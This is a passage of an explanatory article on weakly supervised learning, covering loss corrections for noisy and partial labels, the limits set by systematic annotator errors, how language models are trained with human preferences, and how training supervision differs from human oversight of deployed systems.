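# Weakly supervised learning and AI without human supervision: what it can replace and what it cannot

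## What does human supervision supply, and why try to do with less of it?

Weakly supervised learning trains machine learning models on labels that are noisy, partial or indirect. It is useful because supervised learning, the standard way to train a model for a task, needs many examples that somebody has already labelled with the right answer, and right answers are often expensive and sometimes impossible to get. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, describe the goal as an accurate model that performs about as well as a fully supervised one.

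### Pairs and average loss

A scan of a patient's head and a radiologist's verdict on it, "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage", form an input-output pair, in which the scan is the input and the verdict is the desired output. The output attached to an input is usually called a "label", whoever or whatever supplied it. A label can be as short as a word or as long as the French translation of an English paragraph. A trusted label is one that somebody has checked well enough to count as the truth.

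Given a few thousand such pairs, supervised learning means searching a large family of possible models for the one whose outputs differ least, on average, from the labels. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\widehat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$n$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input (a scan), $y_i$ is its label, and $f(x_i)$ is the candidate model $f$'s output for that scan. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output departs from the label. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label. If the label is "haemorrhage", the loss is about 0.11 when the model assigned it a probability of 90%, and 2.3 when it assigned 10%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time to lower the average loss.

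The hospital wants few errors on scans that weren't in the training data, and the average loss over the training pairs is only a proxy for that. The proxy is good when the training scans resemble future ones and the labels are right. But the formula has no term for whether $y_i$ is correct, so if the radiologist regularly missed small bleeds, the model with the lowest average loss will tend to miss them too.

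### When the labels fall short

Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* sorts the problems with labels into three kinds, and later surveys still use this scheme.

Supervision is incomplete when only some of the inputs have labels. It is easy to collect a million photographs from the internet, but few people can pay to have more than a small part of them labeled. Supervision is inexact when the labels are coarser than the task requires, as when a photo is tagged "dog" but the task is to find where in the picture the dog is. Zhou also gives an example from chemistry, where a molecule can take many shapes and chemists may know that it works as a drug without knowing which shape is responsible. Supervision is inaccurate when some of the labels are wrong, because the annotator was careless or tired or the picture was hard to make out.

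Real data usually mix these faults. In *For AI to Advance, We Need Better Ways to Harness Imperfect Data* (Seal, 2026), the computer scientist Yu Meng, who holds a US National Science Foundation grant to work on weak supervision, gives the example of hospital records. A doctor forgets to write part of the record, and then someone introduces errors while digitising the handwritten notes. A label with any of these faults is a weak label, and weak supervision is training on weak labels instead of trusted ones.

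Several related terms are easily confused. Semi-supervised learning is one response to incomplete supervision. It trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, assuming that similar inputs should get similar outputs, and requires no additional labels. Some writers also call this "weak supervision". Active learning is another response to incomplete supervision, in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples that look most informative and sends only those to an expert for labelling. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for structure in the inputs, such as clusters.

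Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2020), in *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning*, picture the kinds of supervision as a cube with Zhou's three faults as its axes. Ordinary supervised learning sits at the corner where the labels are complete, exact and accurate, and unsupervised learning sits at the opposite corner. Self-supervised learning fits the cube badly. It makes its own labels by hiding part of each input and training the model to predict the hidden part. These labels are plentiful and accurate for that task, but nobody cares about the task for its own sake.

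### How a language model gets its training

Pretraining is self-supervised learning on a very large scale. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, at every position in raw text, much of it from the web. The text so far is the input, the actual next token is the label, and the average loss is the one above. People wrote the text, but nobody annotates it. The resulting model, called a base model, has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue, the model produced "George W. Bush", followed by the governor of Florida and a run of unrelated scraps like those found on web pages.

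Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of a particular task. For a chat assistant, each example consists of an instruction and a good response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the response, so that the model does not learn to imitate users. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, whereas a fine-tuned model answers "Paris". The fine-tuning dataset can be small. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on responses that hired labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts.

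Training on human preferences comes next, and it rests on the fact that people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank the model's own outputs, for some 33,000 prompts. On these rankings they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

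$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being chosen, and if one score is two points higher, that response has a probability of about 88%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice, so a reward model is an ordinary supervised model whose labels are human choices.

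In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward, without an example answer to copy) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The whole procedure used a team of 40 contractors, and labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the preferences were those of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. A chosen response also only has to be better than its rival, and Lambert notes that every response on offer may be wrong.

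### Four jobs

"Human supervision" is a loose phrase that covers at least four jobs. For the model that reads head scans they look like this:

1. Somebody says what the task is: find fresh bleeding, ignore old injuries, and treat a missed bleed as worse than a false alarm.
2. Somebody supplies the outputs, the $y_i$ in the formula.
3. Somebody chooses among the trained models and tests the chosen one, on scans with trusted labels that played no part in the training.
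4. Somebody notices when the model fails in use, and corrects it.

Weak supervision targets the second job by replacing the trusted $y_i$ with something cheaper. At least in principle, it leaves the task, the testing and the correcting unchanged. How those three jobs change when people stop supplying the outputs is a harder question than how to train on bad labels, and the answer determines what "AI without human supervision" can mean.

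These jobs overlap. People who label data keep running into borderline cases that nobody foresaw, and their decisions on those cases partly define the task. Companies that buy preference data know this, and Lambert describes the instructions they agree on with their suppliers as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities. Without labellers, somebody else has to make those decisions, or the outcome will depend on whatever the training data happen to contain.

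Testing depends on the outputs too, since a test needs its own trusted labels. Wang and colleagues examined partial-label learning, where each training example comes with several candidate labels, one of them correct. They found that researchers in the area had no principled way to choose between trained models and did not run their experiments under the same conditions. As a result, a field that had become good at training without trusted labels for a while could not reliably tell which of its methods worked best, and it underrated its older, simpler algorithms.

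Human testing can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the technique, warns against judging a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it. A good result then shows that the model fits those labellers' judgements, but not whether the judgements captured what anyone wanted. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding labellers who had produced no training data, and who preferred the new model about as often as the training labellers did. This rules out a model tuned to the quirks of individuals, but does less to rule out one tuned to habits that hired labellers share.

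Models have already replaced people in some of these jobs but not others. According to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing as the source of responses for fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, but people still have to create the benchmarks and ground-truth labels used for evaluation.

### Why anyone wants less of it

The obvious reason to use less human supervision is cost. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches. The hourly price has also risen with the difficulty of the work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics,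 and up to $120 for software engineers.

Those rates reflect the scarcity of experts as much as cost. Only a radiologist can label a head scan properly, and patients also need radiologists' time. Nodet and colleagues cite experts' limited availability, along with their price, as a reason so many projects have to use imperfect labels. Language-model companies face the same shortage, and Lambert reports that buyers must book labelling work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

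Privacy is another reason to use less human supervision, because annotators have to read the data they label. Ouyang and colleagues took customers' prompts only from a trial interface that carried a notice about training, excluded data from customers who used the models in production, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. The problem is greater with medical records, since each additional annotator is another stranger who reads patients' files.

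More money would ease all of these problems, at least somewhat, but it helps much less when the outputs do not exist, as with translations into most of the world's small languages, or when people cannot judge what the right output is. Mild versions of the second problem are common. Wang and colleagues give the example of doctors asked for the probability that a patient has a certain disease. Doctors find it hard to give an exact figure, and those with different backgrounds give different ones, but they find it much easier to estimate how much more likely one patient is to be ill than another. People disagree even about short texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that when its researchers, who had designed the task themselves, each picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. On problems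 at or beyond the edge of expert ability, there may be nobody whose labels deserve trust, however many people are paid to provide them.

### Supervision and oversight

Everything so far concerns supervision in the narrow sense, the signal used in training to teach a model what to do. Oversight, by contrast, is people's ability to find out what a trained system does and to correct it. It includes the fourth job on the list and the powers and knowledge that job requires.

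Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who can override an automated hiring recommendation. They propose a causal distinction between such roles. A person is constitutive of a process if it produces no output without that person, and corrective if it runs by itself but the person can change or stop it. Someone who must approve a computer's action before it happens is constitutive, but the role becomes corrective if the action will go ahead unless that person vetoes it within thirty seconds.

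Baum and Laux draw this distinction for systems already in operation, but it also helps with training. In ordinary supervised learning, there is no model without the annotator's labels, but once training ends, the annotator has no say in what the model does with the next patient's scan. The model can run without an overseer, which is why somebody needs to be able to interrupt it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that monitors a system's operation and output and intervenes to reduce risk. One of its examples is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a single patient. Another is a designer who watches for a decline in performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. Retraining connects oversight to supervision through labels, because fixing a failure that an overseer notices may involve collecting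 new labels.

Otherwise, the amount of human supervision in a model's training is a poor guide to the amount of human oversight it gets in use. A hospital could buy a model trained on a million expert labels and never check its work, or run one trained on almost none and have a senior radiologist audit it every day. Even a daily audit may not do any good. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work for four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power over the system, epistemic access (being able to know what it is doing), self-control, and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers often miss wrong outputs, and that poorly arranged oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

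Cheaper supervision seems more likely to erode epistemic access than any of the other three conditions. Someone who has labelled thousands of scans knows what a subtle bleed looks like and where a model is likely to go wrong, and a team that has never labelled anything has to get that knowledge some other way. The problem is worse for tasks that people cannot judge. If no expert can tell which output is right during training, no expert can recognise a wrong output in use, and the failure comes to light only through its consequences, if at all.

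## How can a model learn right answers from wrong or partial labels?

A model can learn right answers from wrong labels if the errors are random and somebody knows roughly how often they happen. Each wrong label pushes training in the wrong direction, but the average effect is predictable, and a change to the loss can subtract it. The same idea works for labels that are true but vague, such as "this is not a cat". It fails, even with more labels, when two different answers would produce the same labels or when the errors repeat on the same kind of input.

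### Random flips

Suppose hurried annotators label head scans "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage", and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, whatever the scan looks like. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) calls such noise instance-independent. The chance of an error may differ between scans with and without a haemorrhage, but it is the same for every scan within each group.

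Ordinary training copes with this case better than one might expect. Among scans that clearly show a bleed, 70% carry the label "haemorrhage", and the average loss is lowest when the model assigns that label a probability of 70%. That probability is too low, but the model still picks the right class. Unequal error rates do more damage. If annotators miss 40% of bleeds but never raise a false alarm, scans with a 75% chance of a bleed carry the label "haemorrhage" only 45% of the time, and the model learns to classify them as healthy. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the resulting threshold. With these error rates, the model reports a bleed only when the true probability is above 83%, instead of 50%.

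Their remedy is to change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. For a given scan and the model's current output, let $A$ be the loss if the right answer is "haemorrhage" and $B$ the loss if it is "no haemorrhage". Training sees only the label, so it needs a replacement loss $\tilde A$ to use whenever the label reads "haemorrhage" and another, $\tilde B$, to use whenever it reads "no haemorrhage". If a bleed gets the wrong label with probability $\rho_+$ and a healthy scan with probability $\rho_-$, the replacements average to the true loss when

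$$(1-\rho_+)\tilde A + \rho_+\tilde B = A, \qquad \rho_-\tilde A + (1-\rho_-)\tilde B = B$$

These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

$$\tilde A = \frac{(1-\rho_-)A - \rho_+B}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \tilde B = \frac{(1-\rho_+)B - \rho_-A}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

With a 30% error rate in both directions, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the given label minus 0.75 times the loss on the other label. Take a scan that does show a bleed. Seven times in ten its label is right and the corrected loss is $1.75A - 0.75B$, and three times in ten the label is wrong and the corrected loss is $1.75B - 0.75A$. The average is

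$$0.7\,(1.75A - 0.75B) + 0.3\,(1.75B - 0.75A) = (1.225-0.225)A + (0.525-0.525)B = A$$

If the model assigns the bleed a probability of 90%, $A$ is 0.105 and $B$ is 2.303. The corrected loss is then −1.54 with a right label and 3.95 with a wrong one. The average of these two losses, weighted 70% and 30% respectively, is 0.105, the same as $A$. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a model chosen to minimise the corrected loss approaches the best available model as the number of labels grows, even though training uses no trusted labels.

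Natarajan and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, giving the two labels different weights. If annotators miss 40% of bleeds and raise no false alarms, as in the earlier example, weighting every "haemorrhage" label by 0.7 and every "no haemorrhage" label by 0.3 moves the model's threshold back to 50%. Practitioners had weighted classes like this for years, and the result explains why it worked on noisy data. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, they got more than 88% accuracy, measured against the correct labels.

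### The price in labels

The correction magnifies the effects of chance. At a 30% error rate, the corrected loss differs between the two possible labels by 2.5 times as much as the ordinary loss does. The chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes about $2.5^2 = 6.25$ times as many labels to get the same precision. For an error rate of $r$ in both directions, the number of labels needed is multiplied by $1/(1-2r)^2$.

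| Share of labels flipped | Noisy labels needed to replace one trusted label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

A project with plenty of unlabelled data could reasonably ignore random errors in up to about 20% of its labels, but error rates above 40% are extremely damaging. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) offers buyers a way to compare a small clean dataset with a large noisy one. It shows that correctable noise leaves the rate of learning unchanged (the error still falls with the square root of the number of labels) and only multiplies the error by a constant. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the paper recommends multiplying the price of each kind of label by a penalty for its noise, then starting with the kind that has the lowest adjusted price. With the figures in the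 table as the penalty, a label with a 30% error rate is worth buying only if it costs less than 16% as much as a trusted one.

Even a better method would need more examples when more of the labels are wrong, at least in the simplified problem that Yi, Wang and colleagues (2016) analysed in *More Supervision, Less Computation*. Their data have far more dimensions than examples, and each of the two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The clouds differ in only a few dimensions. Any method that uses the labels to detect this difference needs a number of examples that grows as $1/(1-2r)^2$. If the labels are bad enough, ignoring them and looking for two clusters in the inputs can work better. But getting the most out of unlabelled inputs takes an impractical amount of computation, and Yi and colleagues found that this obstacle shrinks as the labels improve.

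These methods assume that somebody knows the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most correction methods either take the rates as given or need something extra to estimate them, such as clean labels or several noisy labels per example. It describes this requirement as the bottleneck in practice and proposes a loss that doesn't need the rates. Natarajan and colleagues treated the rates as settings to tune and kept the values that did best on held-out data. Another option is to pay for a few trusted labels. If a specialist rereads 400 scans and disagrees with 30% of the labels, the true error rate is probably within five percentage points of that. Four hundred labels are far too few to train a good model, but the error rate estimated from them is enough to make a hundred thousand noisy labels useful for training.

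### Labels that only narrow the answer down

With more than two classes, the error rates form a table with a column for each true class and a row for each possible label. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a corrected loss exists whenever some transformation undoes this table. The labels can be guesses at the class or any other signal whose probabilities depend on the class in a known way, including labels that are true but incomplete.

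A complementary label names a class that the input does not belong to. Suppose that there are $K$ classes and that the label excludes one of the $K-1$ wrong classes at random, each with the same probability. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss if class $j$ is the right answer. Training needs $\ell_y$, the loss for the true class $y$, which equals the sum of all the losses minus the sum over the wrong classes. Nobody knows which classes are the wrong ones, but the excluded class $k$ is a random draw from them, so $(K-1)\,\ell_k$ is right on average as an estimate of their sum. The corrected loss is therefore

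$$\bar{\mathcal L}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_j \;-\; (K-1)\,\ell_k$$

When each label only rules out one class, the training loss for ten classes is the sum of all ten losses minus nine times the loss on the excluded class. With two classes, it reduces to the ordinary loss, because ruling out a haemorrhage leaves only the other class.

Complementary labels, such as "not class 3", carry little information. If ten classes are equally common, a full label provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, whereas "not class 3" leaves nine possibilities and provides only $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits, about a twenty-second as much. *Learning from Indirect Observations* (Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2019) reports an accuracy of 67.3% with 60,000 complementary labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat and truck. The same number of ordinary labels gave 93.1%.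 Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so 67.3% is impressive for labels that never give the right answer, but ordinary labels are the better choice when they are available at a similar price.

The derivation depends on the excluded class being random. If annotators could choose which class to rule out, they would probably say that a cat is not an aeroplane far more often than that it is not a dog, and the loss above would be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the computer pick a class at random and ask a yes-or-no question about it. One answer in ten will be "yes", which is a full label. These answers supply about 70% of the information that the questions produce, so they are worth keeping. Wang and colleagues also derive a loss from a looser assumption. For each class $k$, every picture outside $k$ must be equally likely to get the label "not $k$", whatever it looks like,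 but this probability may vary from class to class. This loss requires knowing the share of each class in the data.

Class shares matter even more when only one class has any labels. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of medical records that list the diseases doctors have found. A patient with no entry may be healthy or undiagnosed. The obvious shortcut is to treat every unlabelled patient as healthy, which punishes the model for recognising the undiagnosed ones. But the size of that mistake is predictable. If a share $\pi$ of all patients has the disease, a share $\pi$ of the unlabelled patients does too, and they look like the labelled ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, give the resulting formula for the average loss:

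$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell_-] \;-\; \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\ell_-] \;+\; \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\ell_+]$$

Here $\ell_+$ is the loss if the patient has the disease and $\ell_-$ the loss if not. The first term computes the loss as if every unlabelled patient were healthy. The second subtracts the sick patients' share of that loss, estimated from the labelled patients, and the third adds their loss under the correct label.

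The formula needs $\pi$, and it must also match how the data were collected. Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama give an example in which half the people are ill. If a clinic takes 100 patients and identifies 20 of the 50 who are ill, 30 of the remaining 80 are ill. If it instead recruits 20 ill patients separately and adds 80 people from the general population, 40 of those 80 are ill. The two datasets look the same, with 20 labelled and 80 unlabelled patients, but the formula above is correct only for the second.

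A model can even learn without labels for individual examples. Suppose 40% of the scans from an emergency ward show bleeds, against 10% of those from an outpatient clinic, and that bleeds look alike in both places, as do healthy scans. Three times the average loss over the ward's scans minus twice the average over the clinic's then equals the average over bleeds, because the healthy scans cancel out. A similar combination gives the average over healthy scans. A model can use these two averages to learn to recognise a bleed, although nobody has labelled any of the scans. Somebody still has to know the two percentages, which usually come from people who examined patients.

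Candidate sets are a more common kind of partial label. A news photograph with three names in its caption gives three candidates for each face. The usual approach is to train the model to increase the total probability it assigns to the names in the set. Over many photographs, a face keeps appearing with one name while the other names vary, so the model learns which name belongs to it. For this to work, the wrong candidates have to vary enough. Most methods also assume that the choice of wrong candidates depends only on the true class, not on the particular picture.

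Confidence differences are useful when experts can compare two cases more easily than they can judge one, like the doctors who find it hard to put an exact probability on a disease. For two patients $x$ and $x'$, the label $c$ is the probability that $x'$ is ill minus the probability that $x$ is. Wang and colleagues show that the following loss is right on average, where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of ill and healthy patients:

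$$(\pi_+ - c)\,\ell_+(x) + (\pi_- - c)\,\ell_-(x')$$

It works because $x'$ is a random patient, whose probability of being ill is $\pi_+$ on average. The quantity $\pi_+ - c$ therefore averages to $x$'s probability of being ill, even though no doctor stated that probability. The loss again requires the class shares, and the pairs must be random. If the clinic showed doctors pairs of similar patients, $x$ would no longer be compared with an average patient, and the weights would be wrong.

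Researchers first treated these settings separately, each with its own loss. More recent methods handle many of them together. *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method. It weights every labelling consistent with the weak information by the model's current probabilities, trains the model on the weighted labels, and repeats. Listing all these labellings would take too long for a large group of inputs, so the method encodes the weak information as a small state machine that reads labels one at a time and accepts or rejects the sequence. The computation then grows only in proportion to the size of the group. In 11 settings, the method's average accuracy was between 0.35 and 7.5 percentage points above that of the best earlier method.

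### When different answers produce the same labels

No algorithm can separate two classes that always appear together in the candidate sets. Suppose two ministers attend every event together, and every caption that names one also names the other. The loss depends only on the total probability the model gives to the names in the caption. Giving a face a 90% probability of being one minister and 5% of being the other therefore produces the same loss as the reverse on every photograph in the archive, and adding more photographs of the pair would not help.

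Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama state the general condition, which statisticians call identifiability. Any two different sets of probabilities for the true class must lead to different probabilities for the labels. They prove that learning from indirect labels requires only this condition in addition to what learning from ordinary labels requires. To show what happens when the condition fails, they sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into four groups, one of which was horse, cat and dog, and gave the model only the group.

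| Labels for training | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|
| 60,000 group labels | 38.7% |
| 60,000 complementary labels | 67.3% |
| 60,000 group labels and 60,000 complementary labels | 88.4% |
| 60,000 complementary labels and 10,000 ordinary labels | 85.7% |
| 60,000 group labels and 10,000 ordinary labels | 90.1% |
| 60,000 ordinary labels | 93.1% |

A model that recognised every group perfectly and then guessed within it would score 40%, so the group labels alone did about as well as they could. Each group label carries roughly 2 bits of information, 13 times as much as a complementary label, yet complementary labels did far better on their own. The amount of information in a label matters less than whether it helps with every distinction the task requires. The group labels became valuable once another source, even a fairly small one, provided information for distinguishing cats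 from dogs.

Wang, Ning and Roth (2020) prove in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* that a mixture of two sources can separate two classes only if at least one of the sources separates them by itself, unless something is known about how the sources relate. Mixing sources can even destroy information. Suppose one annotator is wrong 20% of the time and another, who has misread the instructions, is wrong 80% of the time. Each is informative, since flipping the second annotator's labels would make them 80% correct. But if each labelled half the dataset and it doesn't record who labelled what, the labels are right half the time and are worthless. Recording who labelled each example avoids this and takes almost no effort.

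Learning right answers from wrong or partial labels always requires some knowledge about the labelling, though a little can be enough. Suppose 30% of the labels disagree with some model. Perhaps the model is right and the annotators err 30% of the time, or the opposite model is right and they err 70% of the time. The data fit both explanations equally well. Dismissing the second, as most people would, requires an assumption about the annotators that doesn't come from the data. Wang, Ning and Roth show that for a two-class task with random errors, it is also enough to know which of two annotators is better, by at least some known margin, even if neither error rate is known.

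They also relax van Rooyen and Williamson's requirement that some transformation undo the table of error rates. For example, with three classes, annotators might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question for 10%, 50% and 90% of the inputs in the respective classes. The "yes" rate alone can't determine three class probabilities, so no transformation undoes the table. A rate of 50% could mean the middle class or an even chance of the other two. But if each input belongs to one class for certain, only the first explanation is possible, and the "yes" rate among similar inputs identifies the class.

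Their simplest and most useful condition is that the true label is more likely than any other label at every input, by at least some fixed margin. Ordinary training on the noisy labels will then eventually find the right classifier, with no correction and no knowledge of the error rates, provided that a perfect classifier exists among the classifiers being considered. The true label need not be in the majority. With ten classes, it could appear 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 9%, for a margin of 11 percentage points. The number of labels required may grow as one over the square of the margin, which for two classes is again $1/(1-2r)^2$. For candidate sets, the corresponding condition is that the true class appears in the set more often than any particular wrong class does.

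### Errors that repeat

That condition must hold at every input, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. An annotator can be right 98% of the time overall and still be wrong about nearly every input of a particular kind.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 head scans, 1,000 show a bleed, and 250 of those bleeds are small. The annotators catch every large bleed and raise no false alarms, but they miss 90% of the small bleeds, so 225 labels are wrong, an error rate of 2.25%. Random errors at that rate would have a negligible effect. But these errors are concentrated in scans with small bleeds, and because 90% of those scans are labelled "no haemorrhage", a model minimises its average loss by calling all of them healthy. It learns to detect only large bleeds and misses a quarter of all bleeds. Training it on ten million scans labelled by the same annotators would only make it more certain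 that scans with small bleeds are healthy.

Testing on more labels of this kind hides the problem. The model scores 99.75% because it disagrees with the annotators only on the 25 small bleeds they caught. A model that found every bleed would score only 97.75%, because it would disagree with them on 225 scans.

Loss correction doesn't help either if it uses a single error rate for each class. The annotators miss 22.5% of bleeds overall. Correcting for that rate lowers the threshold, so the model reports a bleed when at least 39% of similar scans are labelled "haemorrhage". Small bleeds get that label only 10% of the time, so the model still misses them. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a correction whose error rates can differ for each input, and this works when those rates are known. If annotators are known to miss 90% of small bleeds, a 10% rate of positive labels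 is strong evidence of a bleed. But measuring that error rate requires someone who can reliably recognise small bleeds, which is the ability the labels were meant to replace.

Real annotators probably make both random and systematic errors. They slip at random when tired, and they also miss the same kinds of cases, because hard cases are hard for everyone. Taking the majority vote of five annotators, the usual remedy for random errors, corrects the slips but makes the systematic errors worse. If each annotator independently misses 90% of small bleeds, the majority misses more than 99% of them.

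Another experiment by Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama suggests how much accuracy can fall when labels depend on the input in ways that a method ignores. They used US census records and hid each person's marital status, which had three possible values. Instead, the model saw only which group a person belonged to and how common each status was in that group. The method assumes that once marital status is known, the person's other attributes, such as age and working hours, reveal nothing more about the group. When the groups were family relationships, which nearly determine marital status, the assumption almost held and accuracy was 67.9%, against 70.7% with ordinary labels. Accuracy fell to 56.6% with groups based on occupation and 49.1% with groups based on education. Some of the drop occurred because education is also less informative about marital status, so the experiment can't isolate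 the effect of the broken assumption.

For confidence differences, Wang and colleagues at least prove a bound on the harm from inaccurate inputs. If the doctors' comparisons and the assumed share of ill patients are both off, the resulting loss exceeds the best achievable by no more than a term that shrinks as pairs accumulate, plus a fixed multiple of the average error in the comparisons and the error in the share. That second term shrinks only if the errors do. The actual harm may be much less than the bound allows when comparisons are too high as often as too low. But the bound doesn't rule out lasting harm from doctors who consistently overrate the risk of one kind of patient.

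### What deep networks do with wrong labels

The theory so far concerns averages over many labels. But a deep network has enough adjustable numbers to fit each training label individually, including the wrong ones, and with enough training it can fit even random labels.

A network usually learns patterns that many examples share before it memorises wrong labels. Early in training, it mostly picks up the shared patterns because those examples all push its parameters in the same direction. The push from a random error is outweighed by the correctly labelled examples around it. Once the network has learned the shared patterns, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and it begins to memorise them one by one. Its accuracy on trusted test labels typically rises and then falls, even though the training loss keeps improving. Practitioners therefore stop training early or drop examples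 whose loss stays high after the first passes through the data. Dropping examples risks losing rare cases with correct labels, which are also hard to fit because few other examples resemble them. Choosing when to stop is easy only with some trusted labels to test on.

Networks can be quite robust to noisy labels before they start to memorise them. Wang, Ning and Roth cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on noisy labels without correction performed worse as the margin between the right label and the closest wrong one shrank. Their theory predicts this pattern.

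Corrected losses can make memorisation worse. At a 30% error rate, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the given label minus 0.75 times the loss on the other label. If the network assigns the given label a probability of 99%, this comes to −3.4. At 99.99% it is −6.9, and it has no lower limit. A small model can't keep lowering the loss this way, because it has to treat similar scans alike and so can't fit both the right and wrong labels among them. A network that can memorise every scan gets the lowest loss by being certain of every label, right or wrong. The losses for complementary labels, unlabelled data and confidence differences also contain subtractions, and Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Li and colleagues report severe overfitting when deep networks train on such losses.

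The usual fix relies on the fact that a true average loss can't be negative. Wang and colleagues apply this to each part of the loss that might go below zero, either setting negative values to zero or taking the absolute value, so that pushing that part further below zero doesn't lower the loss. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but they prove that the bias disappears exponentially fast as the amount of data grows.

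Zhang, Li and colleagues set a target for the network's loss instead of a floor. If 40% of the scans in a set show bleeds, a perfect model's average loss against the label "haemorrhage" is known, at least for certain symmetric losses. They train the network to get as close to that value as possible. Many bad models would also report bleeds in 40% of the scans, but with two sets that have different shares of bleeds, only a model that gets both classes right can hit all the targets. They report consistent gains across class shares and dataset sizes. Their method still depends on the class shares, and they derive how much its guarantee weakens when the shares are wrong.

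Another approach keeps the loss function unchanged and corrects the model's output, and Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama show that several earlier methods are forms of this approach. If the network assigns haemorrhage a probability of 90% and labels flip 30% of the time, the label should be "haemorrhage" with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. Training compares this corrected probability with the actual label. The loss on each example then stays between 0.36 and 1.20, however certain the network is, which limits the influence of a single wrong label. A network that memorised every label would still get the lowest possible training loss, but the correction reduces how much memorising lowers it.

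None of these methods corrects an error that annotators make consistently. Early stopping works because random mistakes have no pattern, so the network learns them slowly. When annotators label most small bleeds as healthy, the network sees hundreds of examples of the same mistake and can learn it as early as anything else in the data. Dropping the examples with a high loss would then remove the 25 small bleeds that the annotators labeled correctly.

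## Can written rules or other models replace human annotators?

Written rules and language models can now do much of the labelling that people used to do, at a fraction of the cost, and on some tasks the best models are more accurate than groups of human annotators. But their errors are mostly systematic, unlike the random slips of a tired annotator. A rule or model tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of input, and corrections for random noise don't fix that.

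### Rules in place of labels

An expert who searches medical papers for drug side effects could label thousands of sentences by hand, or she could write down how she recognises a side effect. If the word "causes" appears after the name of a chemical and before the name of a disease, the sentence probably reports one. A labelling function is a short program that outputs a label when a rule like this applies and abstains when it doesn't. Other labelling functions look the pair up in a database or reuse an older classifier. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed building entire training sets from such functions, even though each one may often be wrong and they contradict one another.

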